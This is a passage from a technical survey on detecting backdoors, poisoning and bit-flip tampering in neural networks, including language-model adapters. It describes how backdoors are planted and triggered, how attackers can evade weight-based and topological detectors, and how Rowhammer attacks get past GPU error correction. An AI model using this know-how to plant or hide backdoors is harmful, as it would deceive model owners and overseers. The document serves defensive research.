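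Weight analysis was still less accurate on larger networks when ICSI held the dataset and trigger type fixed. But networks of different sizes often have different designs, and backdoors may be easier to detect in some designs than in others.

Huster and colleagues found a similar pattern in question answering, where their classifier did better on two simpler language models, Electra and DistilBERT, than on RoBERTa. They suggest that spare capacity matters more than size, because adding a backdoor to a network that needs all its weights for its main task disturbs weights that task depends on. They propose giving models no more capacity than their task requires, which would make tampering easier to detect. Neither team tested this as a defence, and it would be hard to apply to general-purpose language models, which have no single task to size them for.

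### The final-layer test

An examiner who has no example networks may be able to compare the parts of one network with each other instead. *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights* (Fields, Samragh et al., 2021) does this in the last layer of an image classifier, which has one row of weights for each class. The network multiplies each row by z, the list of features from the earlier layers, and predicts the class with the highest total.

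During training, an image changes the row for class i as follows:

Wᵢ ← Wᵢ + η (yᵢ − ŷᵢ) z

Here η is a small step size, yᵢ is 1 if the image's label is i and 0 otherwise, and ŷᵢ is the probability the network gave to class i. The bracket is positive only for images labelled i. In most image classifiers the features z are never negative, because the preceding function (a ReLU) replaces negative values with zero. Images labelled i therefore increase the weights in row i, and all other images decrease them.

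A backdoor breaks this pattern for the attacker's target class. The poisoned images come from every class but all have the target label, and most of their original features are still visible around the trigger. Training therefore increases the target row's weights for features from all the classes, so its average weight should be higher than those of the other rows.

Fields and colleagues use a statistic called Q to measure how far the highest average stands out. Q is the gap between the two highest averages divided by the range of all the averages. Suppose a network with eight classes has average weights of −0.05, −0.04, −0.04, −0.03, −0.03, −0.02, −0.01 and 0.03. The gap is 0.04 and the range is 0.08, so Q is 0.5. The standard threshold for eight values at 90% confidence is 0.468, so the test would flag the last class as a likely backdoor target.

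They tried the test on 174 backdoored and 502 clean networks from TrojAI. For triggers made of small coloured shapes, the test missed 2% of the backdoored networks and flagged 3.8% of the clean ones at a threshold of 0.38. Backdoors triggered by an Instagram filter over the whole image were harder to detect. At a false positive rate of 9%, the test missed 2% of these networks according to the paper's text, but 16.3% according to its table of thresholds. The signal was stronger when the attacker had poisoned more of the training data.

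The test can fail even when the target row grows as expected. In a network that estimates people's ages, the target class had an unusually low average before the attack. The backdoor raised that average, but not enough to make it the highest.

Attacks without a single target class should escape for a more basic reason. They don't make any row unusual. In an all-to-all backdoor, the trigger moves each class to the next one, so every row gains in a similar way. Poisoning that mislabels a single photograph adds only one unusual image to thousands. A file hidden in the least significant digits of the weights barely changes any average. An edited fact usually sits in the middle layers of a language model, and the removal of safety training changes how a model answers a whole range of requests. An architectural backdoor that only ruins the network's answers has no target label.

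### The detectors of May 2026

Two detectors published in May 2026 build on the same idea. In *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*, Yu, Fang and colleagues (2026) first examined why the 2021 test fails on some networks. A class's total is the product of its row and the features, plus a bias. An attacker's training can therefore favour the target class by raising the whole row, only the weights that match the trigger's features, or the bias. Only the first reliably increases the average weight, and which one occurs depends on the network's design and the trigger.

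The detector DFBScanner makes 12 basic measurements for each class, including the average weight, the norm and the bias. It then compares each class with the others in several ways, which expands the measurements to 62 indicators. It combines a selection of these into one score per class and checks whether the profile of scores resembles the average profile of clean networks.

DFBScanner detected 97.17% of 1,200 backdoored image classifiers and flagged 0.95% of 210 clean ones, taking about a millisecond for each. On a larger collection of 4,320 backdoored and 382 clean networks, it detected almost the same share, but the false positive rate rose to 4.19%. On the smaller collection, the 2021 test detected 64.08% of the backdoored networks with a false positive rate of 11.43%, far worse than on the TrojAI networks. The extra measurements also helped with backdoors planted by flipping bits in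 the last layer. DFBScanner found all 40 of these. The 2021 test found only 24, because the flips gave the target row an unusual norm but not always an unusual average.

The other detector, HTell, feeds random numbers into the last part of the network in place of real features. Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing*, argue that a backdoor enlarges the region of possible features that the network assigns to the target class, so the network should assign random features to that class unusually often. For most network designs, HTell averages each class's probability over all the random inputs and flags the network if the highest average exceeds a threshold. It detected 99.03% of 4,850 backdoored networks and flagged 2.11% of 426 clean ones.

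All-to-all backdoors produce no single peak, so for these HTell compares the whole pattern of averages with that of clean networks. This version caught 693 of 700 all-to-all backdoors, with 8 false alarms on 210 clean networks. DFBScanner, which makes a similar comparison by default, caught all 120 all-to-all backdoors in its own test. A detector can therefore find an attack that has no single target class if it has a reference pattern from clean networks of the same design.

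Both papers call their methods data-free, but this only means that the detectors need no images. To set the thresholds, the researchers trained 160 clean and 864 backdoored networks for DFBScanner, and 85 clean and 485 backdoored networks for HTell. Someone who already has a large collection of mostly clean networks may be able to skip this training. When Yu, Fang and colleagues mixed three backdoored networks of each design into the clean ones and looked for outliers, DFBScanner found 51 of the 54 backdoored networks with no false alarms. The two papers share several authors and use similar collections of image classifiers, so neither independently confirms the other.

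### Adapters for language models

Language models are usually far larger than these image classifiers, but an examiner may only have to inspect an adapter. The most common type, LoRA, stores the change to a weight matrix as the product of two thin matrices, ΔW = BA, so the examiner doesn't need to subtract the base model's weights to find the change.

*Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) calculates five features for each of four matrices in one layer: the largest singular value, its share of the total, the entropy of the singular values (low when a few dominate), the norm and the kurtosis. A logistic regression classifies the adapter from these 20 numbers. The researchers expected a backdoor to produce a concentrated change, since a simple rule such as "if this word appears, output that text" should need few directions.

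They trained a separate classifier for each of three language models with 2 to 3 billion parameters, using 400 clean and 100 backdoored adapters. Each classifier correctly labelled all 50 clean and 50 backdoored test adapters. The models' size evidently didn't prevent detection, perhaps because the classifiers were given only the changes each adapter made, not the billions of weights in the base model.

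However, the test adapters were made with the same recipes as the training adapters, and the backdoored ones used the same two triggers, "cf" and "Important update:", and the same range of poisoning rates. The individual features were also inconsistent across models. Kurtosis alone gave an average AUC of 0.98 on Llama but 0.79 on Gemma, where entropy worked best. For some features, even the direction of the difference could change between models. If concentration were a universal sign of a backdoor, the results should be more alike.

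A score from such a classifier is also weak evidence by itself. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) points out that adapter detectors of this kind need a labelled population and return a verdict without identifying the trigger. An examiner who gets an alarm therefore has no trigger to show the supplier. Reese and colleagues suggest using weight analysis to screen models quickly and trigger inversion to confirm the alarms.

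### What the features respond to

A weight detector may respond to backdoors specifically, to any concentrated change in the weights, or to the procedure used to produce the networks it was trained on. Any of these can give a high AUC within one set of networks, but the detector's performance on other attacks would depend on which one it responds to.

The case that a detector responds to backdoors is strongest for the final-layer detectors, because there is a reason for the signal to appear and it appears with many kinds of trigger. But they measure a side effect. Yu, Fang and colleagues froze the last layer of a clean network and trained a backdoor into the earlier layers. The backdoor still worked in most cases, but DFBScanner's detection rate fell to 11.7% on one dataset and 2.5% on another. HTell's rate fell to 10.7% and 5.0% in a similar test, then recovered to 92.1% and 89.3% when Yu,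 Yin and colleagues inserted the random numbers one layer earlier, so the signal had moved to a different part of the network. A detector that depends on an enlarged target class should find bit flips that create one, but there is no reason to expect it to find edited facts, hidden files or the removal of safety training.

Some features respond to concentrated changes. The most extreme row in the difference between the weights of Tanveer's backdoored Phi-2 and those of the original lay 226 standard deviations from the average. A check for outlying rows flagged both altered matrices, while a check for dominant singular values flagged only one, so a badly chosen feature can miss even a very concentrated change. Features of this kind should also detect edited facts, which often act along a single direction, and bit flips that create extreme values. They should miss hidden files, which spread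 tiny changes over many weights, and harmful fine-tuning that changes the weights as broadly as harmless fine-tuning does. They would also flag a harmless correction made with a fact-editing tool, because the editor's intentions can't be inferred from the shape of the change.

The training recipe is the hardest explanation to rule out. A classifier can use any consistent difference between the two groups of examples, including differences in training data or settings that have nothing to do with the trigger. The failure in round 13 and the inconsistent adapter features both fit this explanation. But the linear classifier still worked with a changed trigger in a small experiment. DFBScanner also lost only one to three percentage points of detection on three of its datasets when the researchers set it up with a random half of the attack types, although the other half were still backdoors in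 image classifiers. If a detector has mainly learned a recipe, its AUC doesn't predict how well it will detect other attack families, and it may miss an ordinary backdoor planted by someone who used a different recipe. It could also flag clean networks trained or compressed in an unfamiliar way. Reese and colleagues warn that pruning (removing less important weights) and quantisation can change weights in ways that resemble a backdoor or hide one.

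## Measuring which neurons are active together

Gu and colleagues found neurons that responded only to their yellow square, but they already knew that the square was the trigger. An examiner who doesn't know the trigger can instead record which neurons rise and fall together as the input changes, and look for unusual relationships between them. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2021) introduced the best-known detector of this kind in *Topological Detection of Trojaned Neural Networks*. It uses persistent homology, a mathematical method that tracks how clusters and loops form and disappear in a set of points as a distance threshold rises.

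### From activations to loops

The examiner runs n inputs through the network and records every neuron's activation for each one, which gives a list of n numbers per neuron. For each pair of neurons i and j, the examiner then calculates the correlation ρ_ij. It is 1 if the two activations rise and fall in exact proportion, 0 if they have no linear relationship, and −1 if one always falls in proportion as the other rises. The distance between the neurons is

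d_ij = 1 − ρ_ij

Neurons that are active together are therefore close, even if they sit in distant layers with no direct connection.

The examiner next raises a threshold t from zero, linking every pair of neurons at a distance of t or less and filling in the triangle between any three neurons that are all linked to each other. At first, each neuron is usually its own cluster. As t rises, the clusters merge and some of the links form loops, which triangles eventually fill. The examiner records the thresholds at which each loop appears and fills, and the difference between them is the loop's persistence.

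Suppose four neurons A, B, C and D form a ring. Neighbours correlate at 0.6, so their distance is 0.4, and the opposite pairs (A with C, and B with D) correlate at 0.3, so their distance is 0.7. Below a distance threshold of 0.4, each neuron is its own cluster. At 0.4 the four neighbouring pairs link up, which merges the clusters into one and closes a loop. No triangle can fill the loop yet, because every triangle includes an opposite pair. At 0.7 the opposite pairs link and the triangles fill the loop, so the loop's persistence is 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3.

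Suppose A is in an early layer, B and C in middle layers and D in a late layer, and A and D correlate at only 0.2. At 0.4 the neurons form a chain from A to D with no loop. The links added at 0.7 and 0.8 complete triangles as soon as they appear, so no loop lasts. The loop in the first case persists only because of the strong link between the early neuron and the late one.

### The short-cut hypothesis

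Zheng and colleagues call such a link a short cut and expect backdoors to create them. A trigger is often a small local pattern that early layers can recognise, and the network's answer must depend heavily on whether it is present. The activations of some late neurons should therefore closely follow those of some early ones. *Practical Detection of Trojan Neural Networks* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) had already argued that a short cut must exist, because the trigger sends arbitrary images to the same label.

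To test the idea, Zheng and colleagues trained 70 clean and 70 backdoored copies of ResNet18, a common image classifier, on handwritten digits. They ran ordinary and triggered images through all the networks. In the backdoored networks, clusters merged at lower thresholds on average, meaning the neurons were more strongly correlated. The most persistent loop also lasted longer. Both differences were significant at the 1% level. The most persistent loops in backdoored networks often contained a strong link between an early and a late layer, while those in clean networks hardly ever did.

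The evidence that short cuts explain these differences is weaker. Zheng and colleagues measured a link's length by the number of layers it crossed, then averaged the length of the longest link in each of a network's 500 most persistent loops. The average was higher in backdoored networks (p = 0.017), but only about 10 of the 70 backdoored networks had clearly long links in their most persistent loops. The researchers left the difference between these networks and the rest for later study. The more persistent loops in the other 60 or so may have another cause.

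The choice of inputs probably matters a great deal too. Suppose an early neuron and a late neuron vary independently on ordinary images, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the trigger raises both activations by k. If a share q of the images contain the trigger, the correlation between the neurons is

ρ = q(1 − q)k² / (1 + q(1 − q)k²)

With k = 3 and triggers in half the images, the correlation is 0.69 and the distance is 0.31. With triggers in 1% of the images, the correlation is only 0.08, and with no triggers it is zero. An examiner who uses only ordinary images could therefore miss a short cut.

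### What the two theorems prove

The first theorem proves, in a very narrow setting, that a clean network and a backdoored one can have different loops. The inputs fall into four clusters at the corners of a square, and the networks have two hidden layers of four neurons, where each neuron outputs 0 or 1. An input's horizontal position determines the correct label, and its vertical position acts as the trigger. Zheng and colleagues set the weights by hand so that the clean network ignores the trigger and the backdoored one outputs the opposite label when the trigger is present.

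In the backdoored network, the eight hidden neurons form a ring. Its loop appears at a threshold of 0.42 and fills in at 1.33, a persistence of 0.91, while the clean network has no lasting loop. According to the theorem, the two networks are at least 0.9 apart in "bottleneck distance", a measure of how much two sets of loops differ. That figure matches the loop's full persistence. But under the standard definition, which the paper also uses, a loop with no counterpart counts for only half its persistence, so the distance should be about 0.46.

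Correcting the number would not change the main conclusion, but the theorem shows only that one such pair of networks exists. It does not show that training would produce the pair or that other backdoors create loops. The loop is also not specific to attacks. The backdoored network's answer depends on whether the horizontal and vertical positions have the same sign, and someone could build the same network for a legitimate task that requires this rule.

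The second theorem deals with sampling error, which arises because an examiner can run only a limited number of inputs. It proves that, with enough independent inputs, the loops and clusters calculated from the measured correlations are very likely to be close to those that unlimited inputs would give. The number of inputs needed grows slowly with the number of neurons, but halving the error takes four times as many inputs. A clear difference based on enough inputs is therefore unlikely to be due to sampling error, though the theorem doesn't identify its cause.

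### How well the detector worked

An examiner normally has a few clean images and no trigger. Zheng and colleagues therefore made many copies of each clean image and changed one randomly chosen pixel or small patch in each copy. They ran the copies through the network, took 12 measurements of the network's clusters and loops, and trained a classifier on these measurements from networks already known to be clean or backdoored. The detector needs a labelled collection of networks, as do most classifiers trained on weights alone.

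The differences between clean and backdoored networks were still significant with the altered images, probably because a bright pixel in the right place partly activates the neurons that respond to the trigger. If so, the method should work less well for triggers that change a whole image slightly.

The table gives the results. CIFAR-10 is a set of small photographs in ten categories.

| Networks | Source | AUC |
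|---|---|---|
| LeNet5, handwritten digits | Trained by Zheng and colleagues | 0.89 |
| ResNet18, handwritten digits | Trained by Zheng and colleagues | 0.97 |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | Trained by Zheng and colleagues | 0.97 |
| DenseNet121, CIFAR-10 | Trained by Zheng and colleagues | 0.93 |
| ResNet50, traffic signs | TrojAI round 1 | 0.87 |
| DenseNet121, traffic signs | TrojAI round 1 | 0.69 |

The first four scores come from 120 to 140 networks per row, with a fifth of them held back for testing in each of five repeats. None of the four comparison methods scored above 0.81 on these networks. One of those methods was a classifier trained on simple summaries of the correlations, so the loops and clusters seem to contain information that those summaries leave out.

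However, all the backdoored networks in the first four rows had the same trigger shape, a backwards Greek lambda in a corner of the image. The scores therefore show how well the detector recognises other networks with the same kind of backdoor. The detector did worse in TrojAI's round 1, where the triggers were randomly generated polygons, especially on DenseNet121. The networks and images also differed, so the trigger shape may not be the reason. Reese and colleagues report an AUC of 0.91 for a trigger inversion detector in that round, although NIST tested that detector on networks NIST had kept back.

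Wang and colleagues reported an average AUC of 0.99 for each of their two detectors. When Zheng and colleagues ran one of them on the TrojAI networks, the detector scored 0.45 on ResNet50 and 0.51 on DenseNet121, about the same as guessing. This is another reason to be cautious about scores that researchers obtain on their own networks.

The calculation also takes longer as networks grow. Zheng and colleagues ran their timing tests on 1,496 neurons, which can form about 557 million triangles. Their program took 28 seconds on average, because it could often discard most of the links. Ten times as many neurons would give about a thousand times as many triangles. The survey *Topological Data Analysis for Neural Network Analysis* (2023) describes similar work in which researchers could not include every neuron of a larger network. An examiner would therefore have to choose a sample, and might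 leave out the neurons that matter.

### Short cuts in language models

Two studies give mixed support to the short-cut hypothesis. Both examine Gaperon, a family of English and French language models whose developers planted a harmless backdoor. Three Latin words make the model switch from English to another language.

Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, traced the French version of this backdoor through a model with 8 billion parameters and 32 layers. They copied activations, one component at a time, from a run with the trigger into a run with the trigger scrambled, and measured how much of the switch to French returned. The model combined the trigger words into a single signal in roughly the fourth to eighth layers. The last layer then helped turn that signal into French, accounting for about 62% of the effect.

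This fits the idea that late neurons depend on early recognition of the trigger. But the signal still passed through the middle layers, since disrupting it at any layer stopped the switch to French. In many of the middle and later layers, a classifier trained to recognise French detected almost no French, even though the signal was present. Early and late neurons can therefore be strongly correlated without a separate route between them.

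Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, 2026) found that the language-switching backdoor largely used existing parts of the model. They compared the ten attention heads (components that move information between words) most important to the trigger with the ten most important to choosing the output language normally. In models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters, the two groups shared three to six heads, far more than expected by chance. If other backdoors also reuse normal components, a detector that looks for unusual structure could miss them. But language switching may be a special case, because every multilingual model already has components for choosing a language. Lasnier and colleagues leave open whether harmful backdoors work the same way.

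Neither study calculated loops. *The Shape of Adversarial Influence* (Fay, García-Redondo and colleagues, 2025) did apply persistent homology to language models, but in its main analysis each point is an input rather than a neuron. The method perfectly separated groups of ordinary inputs from groups containing hidden malicious instructions in six models with up to 70 billion parameters. This could help an operator spot attacks on a running model, but it does not show whether someone has tampered with the model.

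In a smaller analysis, Fay and colleagues paired each neuron's activation in one layer with that of the same-numbered neuron in another. Ordinary and malicious inputs gave clearly different patterns when the layers were one or three apart. When the layers were ten apart, the results largely overlapped with those from a control that shuffled the neurons. This overlap is weak evidence against long-range links, because the attack was in the input and the method ignores links between neurons with different numbers.

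Other researchers have used parts of this approach for different purposes. Reese and colleagues describe TopoTrigger, which uses persistent homology during trigger inversion to favour triggers that form one connected patch. In *TEN-GUARD*, Hossain and Oates (2024) look for backdoors in activations using tensor decomposition, which breaks a large table of numbers into simpler patterns. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a detector for language models that looks for attention heads fixed on trigger words. *Probing Neural Topology of Large Language Models* (2025) is closest to the original method because it builds graphs from correlations between neurons, but it uses them to study performance rather than tampering.

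### Which other attacks should create a short cut

A short cut should form when a feature that early layers can detect determines the output almost by itself. The examiner can see the short cut only with inputs in which that feature varies. Few attacks other than ordinary backdoors are likely to meet both conditions.

Bit flips that plant a trigger could meet these conditions, but the result depends on which layer the attacker changes. If the flips affect only the last layer, the earlier neurons behave as before and the correlations between them stay the same, so only the output neurons could reveal the attack. A flip that makes one early weight enormous might create a short cut without any trigger, because the activity of many later neurons would vary with that of a single early one. However, that flip would probably also ruin the network's accuracy, which is easier to check.

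A hidden file should barely change any activation, so it should not affect the loops. Poisoning that makes the network mislabel a single photograph should be almost as hard to detect, unless the examiner happens to test the network on very similar images.

Editing a fact changes the model's answers to questions about one subject. The original model already had to connect the subject's name to an answer, so the edit can replace that connection without creating a new shortcut. Ordinary text would also mention the subject too rarely to affect the correlations much.

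A detector that treats strong links as suspicious might rate a model as cleaner after an attack removes its safety training. The original model has a link between recognising a dangerous request and refusing it, and the attack weakens or removes that link.

Architectural backdoors can connect the input directly to the output, but changing one pixel of a clean image would probably not activate Bober-Irizar and colleagues' checkerboard design.

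These predictions remain largely untested. Zheng and colleagues suggest only that their method might suit other kinds of structural analysis, and Reese and colleagues say it could be applied to other types of network but give no results for them. There appears to be no published test of the topological detector on non-backdoor bit flips, edited facts, hidden files or models stripped of their safety training.

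### A test on poisoning without a trigger

One study, *Be Persistent* (Dolatabadi, Erfani and Leckie, 2024), does cover triggerless poisoning. It calculated the same kind of loops in networks trained on "unlearnable" images. These contain faint added patterns that a network learns instead of the objects, so it fails on normal images. People can add such patterns to their photographs to stop others from training networks on them.

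The researchers trained 70 ResNet-18 networks on clean images and 70 on unlearnable images made by each of six methods. The average persistence of the loops was 0.022 in the clean networks and between 0.028 and 0.044 in the six poisoned groups. All six differences were statistically significant, which supports the idea that an attack without a trigger can make loops more persistent.

The results were very different on a second design, DenseNet-121, where the clean average was 0.027 and four of the six poisoned groups had lower averages, of 0.024 or 0.025. Dolatabadi and colleagues did not build a detector or report an AUC, but their averages and standard deviations allow a rough estimate if the values in each group are normally distributed. For one poisoning method, error-minimising noise, a detector that treated longer loops as suspicious would have an AUC of about 0.98 on ResNet-18 and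 0.23 on DenseNet-121, so a rule learned on one design could do worse than guessing on another.

An examiner could catch these attacks without topology, because the poisoned ResNet-18 networks classified only 13% to 22% of ordinary test images correctly, compared with 87% for the clean ones. A more useful test would use triggerless attacks that preserve accuracy.

The study also tested eight kinds of backdoor on ResNet-18, this time averaging the five most persistent loops in each network. The average was 0.099 for clean networks and 0.176 for networks with a BadNets patch trigger, but only 0.108 for WaNet, which warps the image slightly instead of adding a patch. The same rough calculation gives an AUC of about 0.97 for the patch and 0.58 for WaNet. This fits the expectation that short cuts depend on a local pattern that early neurons can detect.

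Longer-lasting loops can also appear in networks that nobody has attacked. Dolatabadi and colleagues trained networks to recognise features, such as blonde hair, that were much more common in one gender in a set of celebrity photographs. For all ten features tested, ordinary training produced longer-lasting loops than a method designed to reduce this bias. For blonde hair, the averages were 0.138 with ordinary training and 0.088 with the other method. Reese and colleagues also warn that clean networks can learn short cuts, such as associating cows with grass.

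Loops also vary with how well a network generalises to new data. According to the survey of topological methods, researchers have found a correlation between similar measurements and the gap between training and test performance. Zheng and colleagues' clean and backdoored networks had nearly the same test accuracy, so differences in generalisation are unlikely to explain all of their results. However, a detector trained on well-behaved clean networks may raise false alarms on networks that have no backdoor but are biased or badly trained.

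## Detecting flipped bits and files hidden in weights

Statistics that combine thousands or millions of weights or activations can easily miss a single flipped bit or a hidden file. Checking the stored bits directly usually works better.

For bit flips, this check has to happen while the model is running, because the attack changes only the copy in memory.

### What a flipped bit does to a weight

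A 16-bit floating-point number has one sign bit, five exponent bits that set its scale and ten mantissa bits that hold its digits. If e is the value of the exponent bits, the scale is 2^(e − 15). The number 0.5 is 1 × 2^−1, so e is 14, or 01110 in binary. Flipping the top exponent bit gives 11110, or 30, and the number becomes 2^15 = 32,768. Flipping the lowest mantissa bit changes 0.5 to about 0.5005.

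Quantised models often store weights as 8-bit integers from −128 to 127, which the software multiplies by a scale factor. The top bit stands for −128. The number 5 is 00000101, so flipping its top bit gives 10000101, or −128 + 5 = −123. This is a big change, but −123 is still a legal value.

The table shows how each flip affects the statistics of a million weights, assuming their distribution is bell-shaped with a standard deviation of 0.1 in the floating-point model and 30 steps in the integer model.

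| Measurement | 0.5 becomes 32,768 | 5 becomes −123 |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the mean | 0.033 | 0.000128 steps |
| Standard deviation | 0.1 → 32.8 | 30 → 30.0003 |
| Kurtosis | 3 → about 1,000,000 | 3 → 3.0002 |
| Largest absolute value | About 0.5 → 32,768 | 127 → 127 |

An examiner can detect the floating-point flip with almost any statistic, but none of these would reveal the integer flip without an exact copy of the clean model. The mean of a million such weights would vary by about 0.03 steps from one clean model to the next, which is over 200 times the effect of the flip. The largest value doesn't help either, because quantisation normally sets the scale so that the largest weight is already at the end of the range.

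Most flips in 8-bit weights do little harm. Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues (2026), in *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters*, flipped random bits in the 8-bit weights of ResNet18 and found a median accuracy loss of zero. But an attacker can choose which bits to flip. Rahaman, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026), in *BARE-AI*, cite an earlier attack in which 13 chosen flips among 93 million bits cut ResNet18's accuracy from 69.8% to 0.1%. An attack can therefore destroy a model's accuracy while leaving its weight statistics almost unchanged.

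### Bit flips in GPU memory

Large models mostly run on graphics processors (GPUs), but until 2025 researchers had demonstrated Rowhammer mainly on the memory of ordinary processors. In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) produced the first Rowhammer bit flips in the memory of a discrete GPU, an NVIDIA A6000. They found eight flips across the four memory banks they tested. They then attacked five image classifiers with 16-bit weights by flipping the top exponent bit of one weight in each. Every classifier's accuracy fell below 1%, and one fell from about 80% to 0.1%, the accuracy of random guessing among 1,000 categories.

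The attacker had to run programs on the same GPU as the victim, and error correction had to be off. Lin and colleagues found no bit flips on an RTX 3080 or an A100, though they tested few GPUs.

Error-correcting memory would have stopped this attack. It stores check bits with the data and uses them to check for errors whenever a program reads the data. The A6000 appears to use one byte of check bits for every 16 bytes of data, enough to correct one flipped bit in each 16-byte block and to detect two. All eight flips were isolated, so the memory could have corrected them. Lin and colleagues report that error correction slows the GPU by up to 10% and takes up 6.25% of its memory.

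Some users leave error correction off to avoid this overhead, and *GPUBreach* (2026) describes a more powerful attack on their machines. The attack flips bits in the GPU's page tables, which map each program's addresses to physical memory. The attacker can then read and write anywhere in GPU memory, and could replace whole layers of a loaded model. Error correction would not reveal the replacement, because the memory calculates new check bits for every value that any program writes, including the attacker's.

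Later in 2026, error correction proved insufficient to stop these attacks. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) produced about 114,000 bit flips per gigabyte on an A6000, compared with 16 for GPUHammer and 758 for GDDRHammer, the most productive earlier attack.

A simple calculation shows why the number of flips matters so much. A gigabyte contains about 67 million 16-byte blocks, and each block has 8,128 possible pairs of bits. If every bit flips independently with probability p, the expected number of blocks with two flips is about

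67,000,000 × 8,128 × p²

At GDDRHammer's rate, p is about 0.00000009 and the formula gives 0.004 blocks per gigabyte, so uncorrectable errors should be very rare. At GPUThor's rate, the formula gives about 97 blocks per gigabyte. GPUThor tested half a gigabyte of the A6000's memory with error correction off and found 53 such blocks, close to the predicted 48. Across all four GPU models tested, it found 387 blocks with two flips and 2 blocks with three.

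With error correction on, the A6000 had 94 errors that the memory detected but could not correct, about one per hour. Each one stopped every program on the GPU and forced a reset, so an operator would notice. There was also one silent error. Three flips in a block gave the same check result as a single flip elsewhere, so the hardware reported a corrected error and flipped a fourth bit. The researchers used the silent error to take control of the host computer. They could also do this with some of the detected errors, because the damaged data stayed usable for about 10 milliseconds. Using the detected errors worked only if the host lacked a common protection that restricts which memory the GPU can reach.

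These results apply to one generation of workstation GPUs. The researchers found no flips on the newer GPUs they tested with the same type of memory, or on those with HBM, the memory used in many data-centre GPUs.

According to OSG (2026), which coordinates shared computing for research, NVIDIA's August 2026 guidance still recommends error correction, along with isolating the GPU from the host's memory and watching for memory errors and unexpected resets. A sudden rise in corrected errors is a useful warning, but Lin and colleagues found that the A6000's error counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors and then almost stops rising.

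### Checks while the model runs

In addition to using error-correcting memory, operators can calculate checksums, store check bits inside the weights using the method from *SANAI* (Rahaman, Lobo and colleagues, 2026), or monitor the network's activity with BARE-AI.

| Defence | Detection | False alarms | Cost | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error-correcting GPU memory | Corrects one flip and detects two in 16 bytes | None expected, but also reports natural faults | Up to 10% of speed, 6.25% of memory | Three or more flips in a block; data that an attacker's program writes |
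| 32-bit checksum | Every single flip; misses about 1 in 4.3 billion random changes | None while the weights are meant to stay fixed | Rereading all the weights | Changes between checks |
| SANAI | 20 of 20 trials with 1 to 100 flips in one language model | None in those trials | 0.41% more chip area for a hardware checker, no extra memory | Flips in weights it doesn't cover |
| BARE-AI | 91.3% accuracy for one random flip, 97.4% for eight | 4.2% for one flip, 2.9% for eight | Under 4% more chip area, under 3% more energy, about 10% more time | Flips that change activity only slightly |

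A checksum is a short number calculated from a block of weights. The operator calculates it when the model loads, stores it where the attacker can't reach it and recalculates it at intervals. The simplest kind is the sum of the weights. If a flipped bit changes 5 to −123, the sum falls by 128, and this mismatch is just as clear in a block of ten million weights as in a block of ten. But a second flip that changes −118 to 10 would raise the sum by 128 and hide the first. A cyclic redundancy check, which also depends on the position of each bit, would catch this pair. An attacker who knows the formula might still find a combination of flips that leaves the result unchanged, so a checksum that uses a secret key is safer.

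Storing checksums takes little space. ResNet18 has about 11 million weights, and one 32-bit checksum for each block of 4,096 weights would need about 11 kilobytes. If a block failed the check, the operator could reload it from the signed file. The main drawback is the time spent rereading the weights, which encourages operators to check less often. With a check every ten minutes, a damaged model could give wrong answers for almost ten minutes before anyone noticed.

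SANAI can avoid this delay because its hardware version checks weights on their way from memory to the processor. To set it up, the owner flips random bits in each layer and measures how much accuracy the network loses. SANAI then calculates check bits for the highest bits of the weights in the most sensitive layers, and stores these check bits in the lowest bits of the weights in less sensitive layers. A secret key controls how it hides the check bits and which weights it groups together, so that an attacker can't easily overload one group with errors. The version for language models protects the highest four bits of each weight in groups of 12 weights, using 88 check bits per group, and can correct up to 12 wrong bits in each group.

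Rahaman and colleagues flipped 500 chosen bits in a ResNet-18 that classifies small photographs. Accuracy fell from about 95% to 10.1%, and SANAI restored it to 94.9%. In a Llama 3 chatbot with 8 billion parameters, flipping 160 bits cut the score on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge from 70% to 37%, and SANAI restored it to 70%.

However, damage to the parts of a network that SANAI doesn't protect can seriously reduce accuracy. When the researchers attacked a ResNet-18 trained on the larger ImageNet collection, SANAI corrected every group it protected, but accuracy stayed at 1.5% because flips had also damaged the unprotected 90% of the network. The low-order bits can hold check bits for at most about 48% of a model before SANAI has to store check bits in the layers it is protecting. Most of the tests with random flips also assumed that the check bits stayed intact. With 12% of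 bits flipped, the small-photograph classifier was 93.1% accurate under this assumption and 89.3% when the flips could also hit the check bits.

Other defences act on activations instead of weights. The simplest limits each activation to its normal range, so that one enormous weight can't overwhelm the network. Abumandour and colleagues found that this limit did not reduce the success of their attack on any of six 8-bit classifiers, because 8-bit arithmetic already limits activations to almost the same range.

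BARE-AI measures each layer's activations in more detail, including the share that are close to zero and how far they differ from a stored profile of the clean model. A classifier trained on clean and damaged networks then predicts whether someone has tampered with the weights. The overhead doesn't rise with the number of flips the operator wants to detect, whereas error correction needs more check bits to handle more flips.

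Detection accuracy depends heavily on which bit flips. Rahaman and colleagues report 95–98% accuracy for exponent bits, 90–93% for sign bits and only 70–75% for mantissa bits, where the false positive rate was 10–15%. Missing a mantissa flip usually matters less because it changes the weight less. These figures are hard to reconcile with the 91.3% accuracy for one random flip. A 32-bit weight has 23 mantissa bits, eight exponent bits and one sign bit, so if every bit were equally likely to flip, the average accuracy should be about 79%. The tests may have used different settings, but an operator should not rely on the 91.3% figure.

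The false alarms would also be a burden. BARE-AI is designed to give a verdict on each input, so if the reported rates apply to each verdict, 1,000 ordinary inputs would cause about 30 to 40 false alarms.

Detection was weaker for language models, with accuracy between 74% and 95%. To repair damage, BARE-AI resets outlying weights to the layer's average. This raised a ResNet-18's accuracy from 0.1% to 67.4%, close to its original 69.8%, but raised a small Llama model's accuracy only from 22% to 27%, compared with 67.3% before the attack. All the detection rates come from a software simulation that combined three classifiers. The hardware overhead figures are for a much smaller neural network, for which the paper gives no detection rate.

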